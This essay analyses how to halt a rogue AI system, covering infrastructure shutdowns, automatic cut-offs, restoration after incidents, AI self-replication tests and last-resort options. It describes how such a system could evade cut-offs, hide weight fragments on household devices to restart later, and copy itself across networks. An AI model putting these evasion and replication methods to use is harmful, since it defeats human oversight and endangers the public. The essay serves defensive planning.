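Cutting the power to a data centre stops every AI system running there. Disconnecting the building from the grid doesn't stop them immediately, because batteries and diesel generators can keep it running, often for a day or more. Somebody has to switch off the internal supply as well, which also stops everything else in the building. After a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025, staff shut down 551 systems as a precaution, in addition to the 96 that the fire had hit. A week later, fewer than a fifth of the 647 were working again.

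Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list more selective controls for data centres, such as switches that disable chips and limits on the connections between them. They consider software controls easier to subvert. They rate enforcement features built into the chips as low in readiness, their grade for technology without working prototypes.

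The last resort is to shut down a whole service, for example by stopping every train or blacking out a region. This may be the only option when responders cannot tell which sites are compromised, but it harms every customer, including those the AI system would never have reached.

### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher approaches the choice by asking what an AI system needs to keep operating. He lists five kinds of infrastructure, roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. He thinks an advanced AI system would need all five to function worldwide, though it could survive locally with only some of them.

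That is plausible for an AI system that no longer relies on people. A system that still relies on them, like OpenAI's agents in July 2026, needs only computers and a network, because people build the machines and keep the power on. So for now, responders can concentrate on data centres and networks, which are also the least harmful infrastructure to shut down.

He then sorts incidents into three classes, according to how much disruption of infrastructure they justify.

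| Class | Disruption justified | Measures against an accident | Measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond a single facility | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure, mainly data centres, networks and robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, a joint international response |
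| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting cross-border links | Shutting down power and production |

Automatic cut-offs suit accidents because breaking the link between the systems stops the problem, and a false alarm does little harm if the link is easy to restore. An adversary will look for another link, so Gruetzemacher arranges the measures against adversaries as a ladder, in which each step must be authorized at a higher level than the last. He takes the ladder from nuclear strategy, where it was meant to signal resolve to an opponent, but here its main purpose is to keep the response proportionate.

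He expects few incidents to fall between the first two classes. An AI system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so responders would have to go straight from measures in one building to national ones. A developer can usually handle a Class 0 incident on its own premises, but a Class 1 incident needs a government. If the developer hesitates, as OpenAI did in June 2026, the response may become slower and far more disruptive.

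Gruetzemacher also proposes that moving up a class becomes justified when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the more drastic measure would do. This rule would stop a government from cutting off a country's power over a stolen database, but taken literally it makes responders wait too long. A shutdown cannot undo past damage, so it is worth ordering if it would prevent more harm than it causes, even if the AI system has done almost no damage yet.

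### Automatic cut-offs already in use

Three mechanisms that Gruetzemacher cites as models have been in use for decades. American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% drop triggered a halt four times in March 2020.

Some exchanges react much faster. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated selling sent American share prices down several per cent within minutes. A mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in one of the most affected contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. By contrast, the broker Knight Capital had no effective cut-off when its trading software began sending orders by mistake in August 2012, and it lost about $460 million in 45 minutes while staff looked for the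 cause.

Load shedding protects an electricity grid by disconnecting some customers to save the supply to the rest. European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply. Relays begin to disconnect blocks of customers at 49 hertz in continental Europe and 48.8 hertz in Britain. Each relay acts in a fraction of a second, without human approval.

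On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British power line and two large generators disconnected from the grid. To protect the grid, relays cut off about 1.1 million customers less than 80 seconds after the strike. Engineers could easily reset this cut-off from a control room, and they reconnected all the customers within 45 minutes. But the disturbance also triggered protective shutdowns on dozens of electric trains. About 30 of them would not restart until a technician arrived to reset them, and some passengers waited for hours.

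Stopping a process quickly helps only if the plant can stay safe afterwards. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, or scram, pushes control rods into the core and ends the chain reaction within a few seconds. The fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full output, so pumps must keep cooling it for days. At Fukushima in Japan, three reactors shut down automatically during the earthquake of 11 March 2011. The tsunami knocked out power to their cooling systems less than an hour later, and all three melted down.

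Accidents that call for this kind of protection may become more common. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled. Errors spread from one part to the next and leave people little time to understand them. Jackson, a RAND researcher, expects AI agents to make such accidents a normal feature of economic life. A cut-off helps because it does not depend on anyone understanding the failure. For instance, a wholesaler could set its ordering software to stop whenever a day's orders exceed three times the usual number, and wait for a buyer to look at them.

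### How an adversary could get round them

A cut-off triggers when one measurement crosses a set limit, and many limits are public. An AI system could drain a wholesaler's stock by placing twice the usual orders every day, if that stays below the limit. It could also cause harm that shows up only in measurements that aren't connected to a cut-off.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was an accident, but it shows how much damage such a gap can do. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the trouble began with high voltage in Spain. Generators disconnected to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further and made more of them disconnect. Load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed for falling frequency and could not stop the collapse. It can even make matters worse,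 because it often disconnects customers' solar panels along with the customers, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* notes.

Spain had large coils called shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32, operators had about 58% of that capacity connected and had to switch in the rest by hand. The grid collapsed less than a minute and a half later. ENTSO-E's panel now recommends switching the reactors automatically.

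An adversary can also attack the cut-off itself. In 2017, intruders tampered with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were meant to shut it down in an emergency. In June the controllers shut down part of the plant, and staff took this for an equipment fault. They discovered the intrusion only after a second shutdown in August. The cut-off worked both times, but the plant restarted after the first shutdown with the intruders still in its systems.

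An adversary can trigger a cut-off on purpose, and more drastic cut-offs are more attractive targets. China's stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, because investors who expected a halt rushed to sell before it and so triggered it. No one planned that, but an AI system with enough money or enough false data could trigger a halt deliberately.

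Gruetzemacher wants every cut-off to fail safe, so that compromising it disconnects the system it protects. This is right for a data centre full of AI agents, but disconnecting a city's water supply is the harm a hostile AI system would be trying to cause, and it could do so by sabotaging the cut-off. A safer default there is to switch each pump to local control. He also wants large power plants to keep a physical shutdown control that no software can override, and to require two people to authorise a restart. This control would be harder to abuse, since an AI system would have to persuade or impersonate people to use it.

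### The record of six shutdowns

No AI system caused any of the incidents in the table. Four were malicious and two were accidents. Most of the times were measured, often by the companies involved, but they apply to an AI system only by analogy.

| Incident | Cause | Time to shut down | First service back | Near-normal service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Malicious | Attackers hit three companies within 30 minutes of one another | Within 3–6 hours, by hand | More than 2 months for the control systems |
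| Maersk (shipping), June 2017 | Malicious | Just over 2 hours to disconnect its network | A few days, for some bookings | About 10 days to rebuild the main systems |
| Colonial Pipeline (US fuel), May 2021 | Malicious | About 70 minutes from finding the ransom note | 5 days 11 hours | 8 days |
| Jaguar Land Rover (cars), September 2025 | Malicious | No exact time published | 37 days | About 11 weeks |
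| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Accidental | 78 minutes to withdraw the update | Within hours, for some machines | Nearly 11 days for 99% of machines |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Accidental | 27 seconds from the first major loss of generation | Within hours, area by area | 12 hours in Portugal, 15½ in Spain |

On 23 December 2015, attackers disconnected substations at three Ukrainian power companies. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that about 225,000 customers were affected. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations and supply to 80,000 customers from 15:30. Crews drove to the substations, switched them to manual control and closed the breakers by hand, and every customer had power again by 18:56. SANS reports that the control systems were still infected at the time. All three companies were still operating under constraints when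 the CISA alert first appeared on 25 February 2016.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's security centre, rates the outages' impact as low for Ukraine's power system as a whole but probably high or critical for the affected companies. Customers and engineers would give very different answers about how long restoration took.

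Colonial stopped its pipeline as a precaution after the criminals locked up its business computers, in case they could also reach the equipment that ran the pipeline. No evidence emerged that they had reached it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned*, the shutdown affected 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply and led to shortages at filling stations. Colonial temporarily ran one section by hand, using fuel in storage. Customers still had to wait after the restart, because fuel moves at little more than walking pace and takes over two weeks to get from Houston to New York.

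Jaguar Land Rover also shut down its own systems at the start of September 2025, and restarted production in stages from 8 October. Its factories depended on the same network for ordering parts, paying suppliers and registering finished cars, so a working assembly line was of little use without it. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the cost of cyberattacks, estimated the damage to the British economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. Most of the cost came from lost production at the company and its suppliers.

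The CrowdStrike outage is the clearest example of a fast shutdown followed by a slow restoration. On 19 July 2024 the security firm sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed computers could not start properly and many could not download the correction. Someone had to go to each of these machines, start it in a special mode and delete a file. Delta, an American airline, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Developers could face the same problem if a misbehaving AI model has already changed the settings of thousands of controllers by the time they withdraw it.

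How much people had to repair or rebuild, and whether they could run the service in the meantime, explain more of the difference in restoration times than whether the outage was malicious. Malicious acts caused both the shortest and the longest outages. But the victims of the two accidents had the advantage of not having to search their systems for an intruder before switching them back on. These six famous incidents are also not a fair sample, because short outages rarely become famous.

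### Why restoration takes longer

An electricity grid is hard to restart after a total shutdown because most power stations need electricity from the grid to run the pumps, fans and control computers they use to start. A few stations, mostly hydroelectric, can start on their own, which engineers call a black start. Such a station energises a line and then a small area around it, called an island. Operators add customers a few at a time, because too many at once would lower the frequency and stop the generator. When several islands are stable, operators match their frequencies and join them.

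Restoring a grid is much quicker when a neighbour can supply power. According to ENTSO-E (2025), Spain was receiving power from France 11 minutes after the blackout on 28 April 2025, and from Morocco after 31 minutes. Portugal borders only Spain, which had also lost power. Portugal's two black-start stations failed at first and succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain came back into service at 18:36, six hours after the collapse, and sped up the rest of Portugal's recovery. If an adversary had also taken down the neighbouring grids, both countries would have depended entirely on black starts. Several of Spain's failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those areas from adjacent regions.

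Power Magazine lists other causes of delay. Voice communications failed at local network companies and power stations, though not at the national operators. Rooftop solar panels that nobody could monitor or control upset the balance of the small islands. ENTSO-E's panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not rely on the public telephone network. Spain and Portugal restored their grids in less than a day using working control computers that nobody had reason to distrust. If an AI system were inside those computers, the same steps would take longer, and it could switch off newly energised areas.

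Computer networks are slow to restore because staff must first find a copy they can trust to rebuild from. The NotPetya malware, which was aimed at Ukraine, spread to the shipping company Maersk on 27 June 2017 and destroyed the data on its computers around the world. Maersk had backups of most individual servers, but it had lost its domain controllers, the machines that store the list of users and what each may do. Without them, the other backups were of little use. One domain controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived. The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and a colleague flew it to England. Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days, work that its chairman said would normally take six months.

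Maersk knew that the surviving copy was clean because it had been switched off. An intruder that has been inside a network for a year may have altered every backup the company still has. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, recommends routinely recording the known-safe condition of systems to have something to restore from. The recordings would have to be kept offline and include some from before the intrusion. For freight companies, restoring the software also does not correct the records. If an AI system has been changing delivery data for a month, somebody has to count what is in the warehouses.

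Manual fallback shortens an outage only if people can still do the work. SANS warns that utilities more automated than Ukraine's might be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually. When criminals attacked the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019, retired workers came back to help run plants on paper. Maersk handled about 80% of its usual volume without its computers, according to its chairman. Both companies still had current or former employees who remembered how to work this way. In ten years there will be fewer such people, and a company that has handed its dispatching to AI agents may have none.

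How fast a utility can switch to manual control depends on the number of its crews as well as their skills. Kyivoblenergo needed crews for 30 substations. A hypothetical utility with 600 affected substations and 60 crews would take ten hours to switch them all if each crew needed an hour per site, including the drive.

The hardest delay to shorten is the search for hidden footholds. Staff can prove that a system is compromised by finding one piece of malicious code, but no single finding proves that it is clean, so managers have to decide when to stop searching, usually under pressure from customers. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis and restoring full operation only after checks. He also points out that a contained AI system would probably avoid visible activity, which would make reconnecting tempting. Replacing all the affected computers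 would give much more confidence that no footholds remain, if replacements were available.

The Ukrainian companies could restore power before that search ended because they had cut the substations off from the infected computers. After the attack, CISA advised owners to plan how to operate or shut down safely on the assumption that the control system is actively working against them, an assumption found in few emergency plans written for equipment failures.

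### When a shutdown does more harm than the attack

Shutting down the Colonial pipeline did more harm than the intruders had done, though the company could not have known that when it made the decision at six in the morning. Comparing harm per hour helps show when a shutdown would be worthwhile.

Suppose that an AI system has entered the control centre of a national grid the size of Portugal's, which, according to Digital Substation, was supplying 5,900 megawatts when it failed in April 2025. The AI system keeps disconnecting customers, so 3% of the load is without power at any time. Responders have three options. They can leave the grid running while they look for the AI system. They can switch to manual control for 48 hours and supply 90% of the load. Or they can shut down the whole grid for six hours, disconnect the control centre and restart the grid over the next 12 hours, which is how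 long Portugal's restart took. If the supply returns at a steady rate, half the load is without power on average during the restart. The 3%, the 90% and the lengths of the manual operation and the shutdown are assumptions.

| Option | Load without power | Energy not supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the grid running | 177 MW | 177 MWh for every hour of the attack |
| Manual control for 48 hours | 590 MW | 28,320 MWh in total |
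| Full shutdown and restart | 5,900 MW for 6 hours, then 2,950 MW on average for 12 hours | 70,800 MWh in total |

Each hour of full shutdown does 33 times as much harm as an hour of the attack. The attack would have to last 400 hours, or nearly 17 days, before customers lost as much electricity as they would in the shutdown. It would have to last 160 hours, or almost a week, to match the loss under manual control. If responders expect to remove the AI system within a few days, and it can't do anything worse than it is already doing, they should leave the grid running.

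The second condition is the doubtful one. Suppose the AI system could also damage equipment and leave a fifth of the load without power for 30 days, a loss of 849,600 MWh. Manual control is worthwhile if it prevents the damage and the chance of damage would otherwise exceed one in 30. For a full shutdown, the chance would have to exceed one in 12. Both thresholds are slightly too high because they leave out the smaller harm that ending the attack also prevents.

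Manual control loses less than half as much electricity as a full shutdown, so it is the better choice whenever crews can get it working in time. If they need ten hours to reach all the substations, the AI system can damage equipment before they finish. Shutting down at once prevents that but loses an extra 42,480 MWh, which is worthwhile only if the chance of damage during those ten hours is greater than one in 20. Responders will never know this probability precisely, but they may be able to tell whether the AI system has shown any sign of targeting equipment and whether it has had access to controls that could damage that equipment.

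A full shutdown does more harm than the megawatt-hours lost would suggest. Operators who cut off 10% of the load can rotate the cuts and spare hospitals, whereas a full shutdown leaves every hospital on its generators. Backup batteries for telephones and substations also run down within hours, so a shutdown that lasts longer than planned is harder to reverse. An adversary that still has some access can also interfere with the restart, when the grid is most fragile.

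Cutting power to part of a grid can be justified when the alternative is losing the whole grid. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations across Texas, and operators ordered cuts that left millions of homes without electricity, many for days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, many from the cold. But the grid had been less than five minutes from a collapse that officials said could have lasted weeks, so the cuts were the right decision despite the terrible harm they did.

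Preparation can affect the decision more than better estimates can. In the example, if training and spare crews cut the load lost under manual control from 10% to 5%, manual control would be worthwhile at a one in 60 chance of damage instead of one in 30. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument for stockpiling food and medicine. Leaders who expect the country to cope with a shutdown are more likely to order one while it can still help.

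## Stopping a system that has copied itself across networks

Disconnecting a control centre ends an attack only if the AI system is running nowhere else. If it has copied itself to other machines, each copy can continue the attack and make more copies, so responders have to find and stop all of them. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that, for this reason, researchers expect such attacks to be far harder to stop. No AI system is known to have spread this way outside a laboratory, so the available figures come from tests, ordinary self-spreading software and scenarios.

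### What a copy needs

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. A copy also needs software to run the weights and instructions to follow. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent copying its weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines without human supervision.

The weights are a large file. Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese open-weight model, take up about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Sending them at 100 megabits a second takes more than two and a half hours. The receiving machine also needs chips with enough memory to hold them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran this model on two H100s, Nvidia data-centre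 chips that few homes or offices have.

Somebody also has to pay for the machines and their electricity. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, running a thousand copies, each on two chips, costs $120,000 a day. An AI system could steal access instead, but the owner may notice that the chips are busy.

*Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents like OpenClaw, which keep their character and instructions in a few text files and use a model running elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself by copying those files, without copying the model. But every copy depends on the model's supplier, which can cut off all the copies it recognises.

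### Tests of self-replication

Earlier tests covered only parts of the process. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes RepliBench, in which models attempt component tasks in a closed environment. Air and colleagues, who work with the research organisation Palisade, tested the whole sequence by telling AI agents to break into a server on a test network, install a model there and start it. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

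| Model doing the copying | Released | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 in 36 runs | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 in 37 runs | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 in 36 runs | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 in 47 runs | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 in 36 runs | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | – | 9 in 47 runs | 19% |
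| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 16 in 48 runs | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and its success rate with those runs included was only 7%. Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model, though, because users can retrain it to refuse less.

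Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single chip, spread without human help from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The larger Qwen model was less reliable, with a success rate that fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. At those rates, an unaided chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

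These conditions were far from real ones. Each server had one simple, deliberate weakness, no defences and a suitable chip available. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that a model as powerful as Mythos needs too much computing power to feasibly replicate itself at present. The copies also did not have to survive for long. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's ability to keep copies going separately from its ability to make them, which is sensible because a copy that the server's owner deletes the next morning adds little to the spread.

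Data-centre chips may not be essential, however. In research for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman tested small models on cheap hardware (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 2026). Household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens are numerous and often badly secured. Zhou and Freeman split a model of 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing $55 each. According to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, which is roughly a thousand words an hour.

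In another of their tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to spread a smaller model through eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. But Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* notes that the more capable models needed separate computing infrastructure, so the model that spread was weaker than the model spreading it. The tests also simplified breaking into each device. Small models may improve with practice. When each generation left notes on what had worked, one model's success rate at setting up a copy rose from 45% to 84%, according to iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian account of the research.

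Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They call this projection rough and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They expect one to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a swarm of such systems could be ready in 6 to 12 months. The tests do not support a forecast that precise, because nobody has yet shown a small model breaking in, installing itself and moving on under realistic conditions.

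### The race between spread and removal

Suppose that an AI system makes new copies at rate g and responders remove them at rate r, each as a fraction of the existing copies per day. If there are N₀ copies at the start, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((g − r)t)

The number of copies falls only if r is greater than g. This means responders must be able to halve the copies, if no new ones appeared, in less time than the system takes to double them. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g.

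In a hypothetical example, a system has 100 copies when somebody detects it and doubles every two days, so its growth rate g is about 0.35 per day. If responders can remove half of all copies each day, the removal rate r is 0.69 per day, and the number of copies halves every two days even as the system keeps copying itself. Responders reach the last copy in about 13 days. Each two-day delay in starting adds two days of removal, so they finish four days later.

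That is optimistic, because it assumes responders work faster when there are more copies. A team that has to visit or examine machines can handle only a limited number a day. The last column of the table assumes a limit of 500 a day.

| Delay before removal starts | Copies by then | Time to clear at half of all copies a day | Time to clear at 500 copies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 13 days | 5 hours |
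| 4 days | 400 | 17 days | 22 hours |
| 6 days | 800 | 19 days | 2.3 days |
| 8 days | 1,600 | 21 days | Never |
| 10 days | 3,200 | 23 days | Never |

If the team can remove at most 500 copies a day, the system makes new copies as fast as the team removes them once there are about 1,440. A team that starts on day 7 finishes in about four and a half days, but one that starts on day 8 never catches up unless it gets more people or the system runs out of machines to infect. OpenAI took almost 23 days in 2026 to stop the agents that had taken over its package store. In 23 days, 100 copies that doubled every two days would become about 290,000.

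Growth soon slows as the system uses up suitable machines, and so does removal, because responders find the conspicuous copies first. If they miss one copy and stop looking, that copy can multiply back to 100 in 13 days.

Few removal rates have been measured. One comes from a trial, published in 2019, on Mirai, malware that infected home routers and cameras from 2016. A medium-sized internet provider quarantined infected customers until they had dealt with their devices, and 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, which corresponds to halving them every 3.8 days. In comparison groups that received no warning, 58% to 74% of infections disappeared in the same time, probably because Mirai does not survive a restart. iXBT reports the 92% figure as applying to the whole Mirai botnet, but it covers only the quarantined customers in this trial.

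Quarantine at that speed would outpace an AI system whose copies doubled every week, but not one whose copies doubled every three days. Zhou and Freeman's "days" covers both cases. Making devices harder to enter lowers g, so it helps even if removal gets no faster. Britain, for instance, has banned default passwords on new household devices.

### Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry

*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without human help, have spread around the world several times. None of these worms used AI, so their response times apply to an AI system only by analogy.

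| Worm | Speed of spread | Time to an effective response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, January 2003 | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | Hours, to block its traffic | Renewed activity in late 2016 |
| Conficker, November 2008 | Nearly 9 million machines in 8 weeks, by one estimate | About 12 weeks, to the public launch of a joint effort | Nearly a million infected machines in 2015 |
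| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 machines in a few days | About 7 hours, by accident | A variant stopped chip factories in August 2018 |

The Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. It infected at least 75,000 machines and carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone overloaded networks. Bank of America's customers could not use many of its cash machines, and emergency dispatchers near Seattle had to work on paper. The worm also disabled a safety display for nearly five hours at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which was not generating power at the time. Nobody could have organised a response in ten minutes. The only defence that worked in time was a patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier and that many customers had not installed.

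Conficker spread more slowly but could receive new instructions. Each day, infected computers checked hundreds of new web addresses for them, and Conficker's creators needed to register only one. Security firms, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the addresses first. In April 2009, a new version began choosing from 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had to coordinate with registries in more than 100 countries. The group largely stopped the creators from using the network of infected computers, although the new version could also pass instructions directly between infected machines.

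The group had far less success in cleaning up the computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten of Delft University of Technology studied six years of data and found in 2015 that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. Infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Conficker was mostly contained within months but still not fully removed after six years. Its creators had abandoned it by then, but an AI system on the same machines could have kept acting without its creators.

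WannaCry locked files and demanded a ransom, disrupting about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed an unregistered web address in its code and registered it for about $11 to track infections. He did not know that WannaCry was designed to stop if that address answered. His registration prevented most new infections but did not unlock any files, and other versions lacked the check. One of them halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, for up to three days in August 2018.

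In all three cases a fix existed before the worm appeared, but some machines still lacked it years later. The international effort that most resembled a planned response took three months to organise, even though the participants agreed on the aim and no government objected.

### Differences between a worm and a large AI model

Some differences favour responders. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are about 300 million times as large as Slammer, which was 376 bytes long. A worm can run on almost any computer with the right flaw, whereas a large model needs costly chips that a limited number of companies own. The model also uses so much electricity and data that owners have a good chance of noticing it. Each copy took 54 minutes in the Palisade test, about 380 times Slammer's doubling time, and real targets would take longer to find.

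The other differences favour the AI system. Each version of these worms had a fixed set of ways into a computer, so defenders who had analysed it knew what to close. An AI system can look for another flaw, and different copies may find different ones. It could also detect responders' attempts to block it and change its behaviour. It is unlikely to have a kill switch like WannaCry's, because a capable system could remove it.

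An AI system could also prepare for its own removal. Gruetzemacher suggests that it could store its weights in pieces on many household devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when authorities relax containment. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the restarted model might run extremely slowly, but it would have information about what had gone wrong the first time.

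The size of the model therefore matters a great deal. A small model on household devices would, somewhat like Conficker, spread slowly and be very hard to eliminate. A large model could do more harm but has fewer places to run. In the most difficult case, small copies keep looking for a chance to restart a large one.

### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) considered what the US government could do if all this failed. He assumed that an AI system was spreading around the world, could survive without human maintainers and was an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government. He also assumed that officials already knew this, so his scenario starts after detection and attribution, when they have to choose a countermeasure. He looked only at options that the United States might carry out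 alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

*Shutting down the internet* would aim to stop the system from spreading further and coordinating its copies. The most practical target is the directory that converts names, such as web addresses, into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this directory. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But the root servers have almost 2,000 duplicates, and most lookups would work for about another day because so many computers store recent answers. A capable AI system could also bypass the directory by using numerical addresses directly.

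Stopping the traffic would be harder. The US government would need control of nearly all the large companies that carry traffic between networks, and most of those companies are probably abroad. There are also more than 1,000 exchange points (the buildings where networks connect to one another) and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to help. Closing the busiest exchange points would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would carry some of the rest.

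Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet, while keeping payments, emergency services and industrial control systems running. This would be a great deal of disruption just to slow a system that might need only a few surviving connections.

*A nuclear electromagnetic pulse* would be meant to destroy the electronics the system runs on. Nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude produce a burst of radiation that induces damaging voltages in wires on the ground. The effect is strong only over a fairly small area, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

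Even then, Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much equipment would fail without trying it. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls, like many data centres, reduces it about tenfold. The electricity grid is more exposed, so a government might destroy the power supply that people need to fight back and leave the AI system's best-protected computers intact. Using the pulse would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option at all, and these problems seem to justify a stronger conclusion.

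Vermeer describes two kinds of *AI tools* that would pursue the rogue system through the networks. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue system on infected machines and delete it. If its designers keep it under close human control, it may be too restricted to win, but with enough freedom to win, it may escape control itself. Its owners could give it whole data centres, which would be a large advantage over a rogue system that had to scavenge for computing power.

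Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. They could also disrupt the networks they are meant to protect. In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It spread widely and overloaded networks, including the US Navy's.

Slower and more controlled removal does work. In January 2025 the FBI announced that it had remotely deleted a Chinese group's malware from about 4,258 American computers. It had obtained the first court warrant in August 2024, and the malware had been on some machines for years. This is a useful precedent for the last stage of a response, but five months is 75 doubling times in the invented example, and the malware did not resist removal. Gruetzemacher also thinks AI tools are better suited to removal than to containment, because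 they cannot quickly cut off what a system needs to operate.

Vermeer found none of the three options reliable, because each depends on several assumptions that are unlikely to all be true. He concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing the scenario matters more than having a weapon against it.

His conclusion does not cover local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to data centres, or non-technical ones, such as deterring or persuading the AI system. He also set aside microwave weapons and physical strikes on power or computing sites because he thought they would be hard to apply worldwide. He does not claim that these measures would fail. The local measures he left out are the most promising for stopping an AI system that needs large computers.

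### Finding and switching off the computers

Barnett and colleagues reach a similar judgement. They think shutting down the data centres would be relatively straightforward technically if the AI system runs only there. If it has spread widely across personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down, and finding all the copies might be effectively impossible.

The second case is less hopeless, because scattered computers have so little computing power. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly television boxes and cheap routers, had more than two million machines at its peak. 华尔街见闻 reports Zhou and Freeman's estimate that two million such devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model they tested, with a combined output equal to about 40 H100 chips, enough to fill five ordinary AI servers. Closing the data centres might leave most of the copies in existence, but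 it would remove nearly all the computing power that a large system could use. The remaining copies could still steal passwords or interfere with poorly protected equipment, so the search for them would have to continue.

Switching off computers also changes the race described above. Suppose that a few cloud companies, which rent out computers in their data centres, host 90% of the 3,200 copies that exist after a 10-day delay. If they all suspend those copies at once, 320 remain. The team that removes 500 copies a day, which could not keep up with 3,200, can clear the remaining 320 in about 17 hours.

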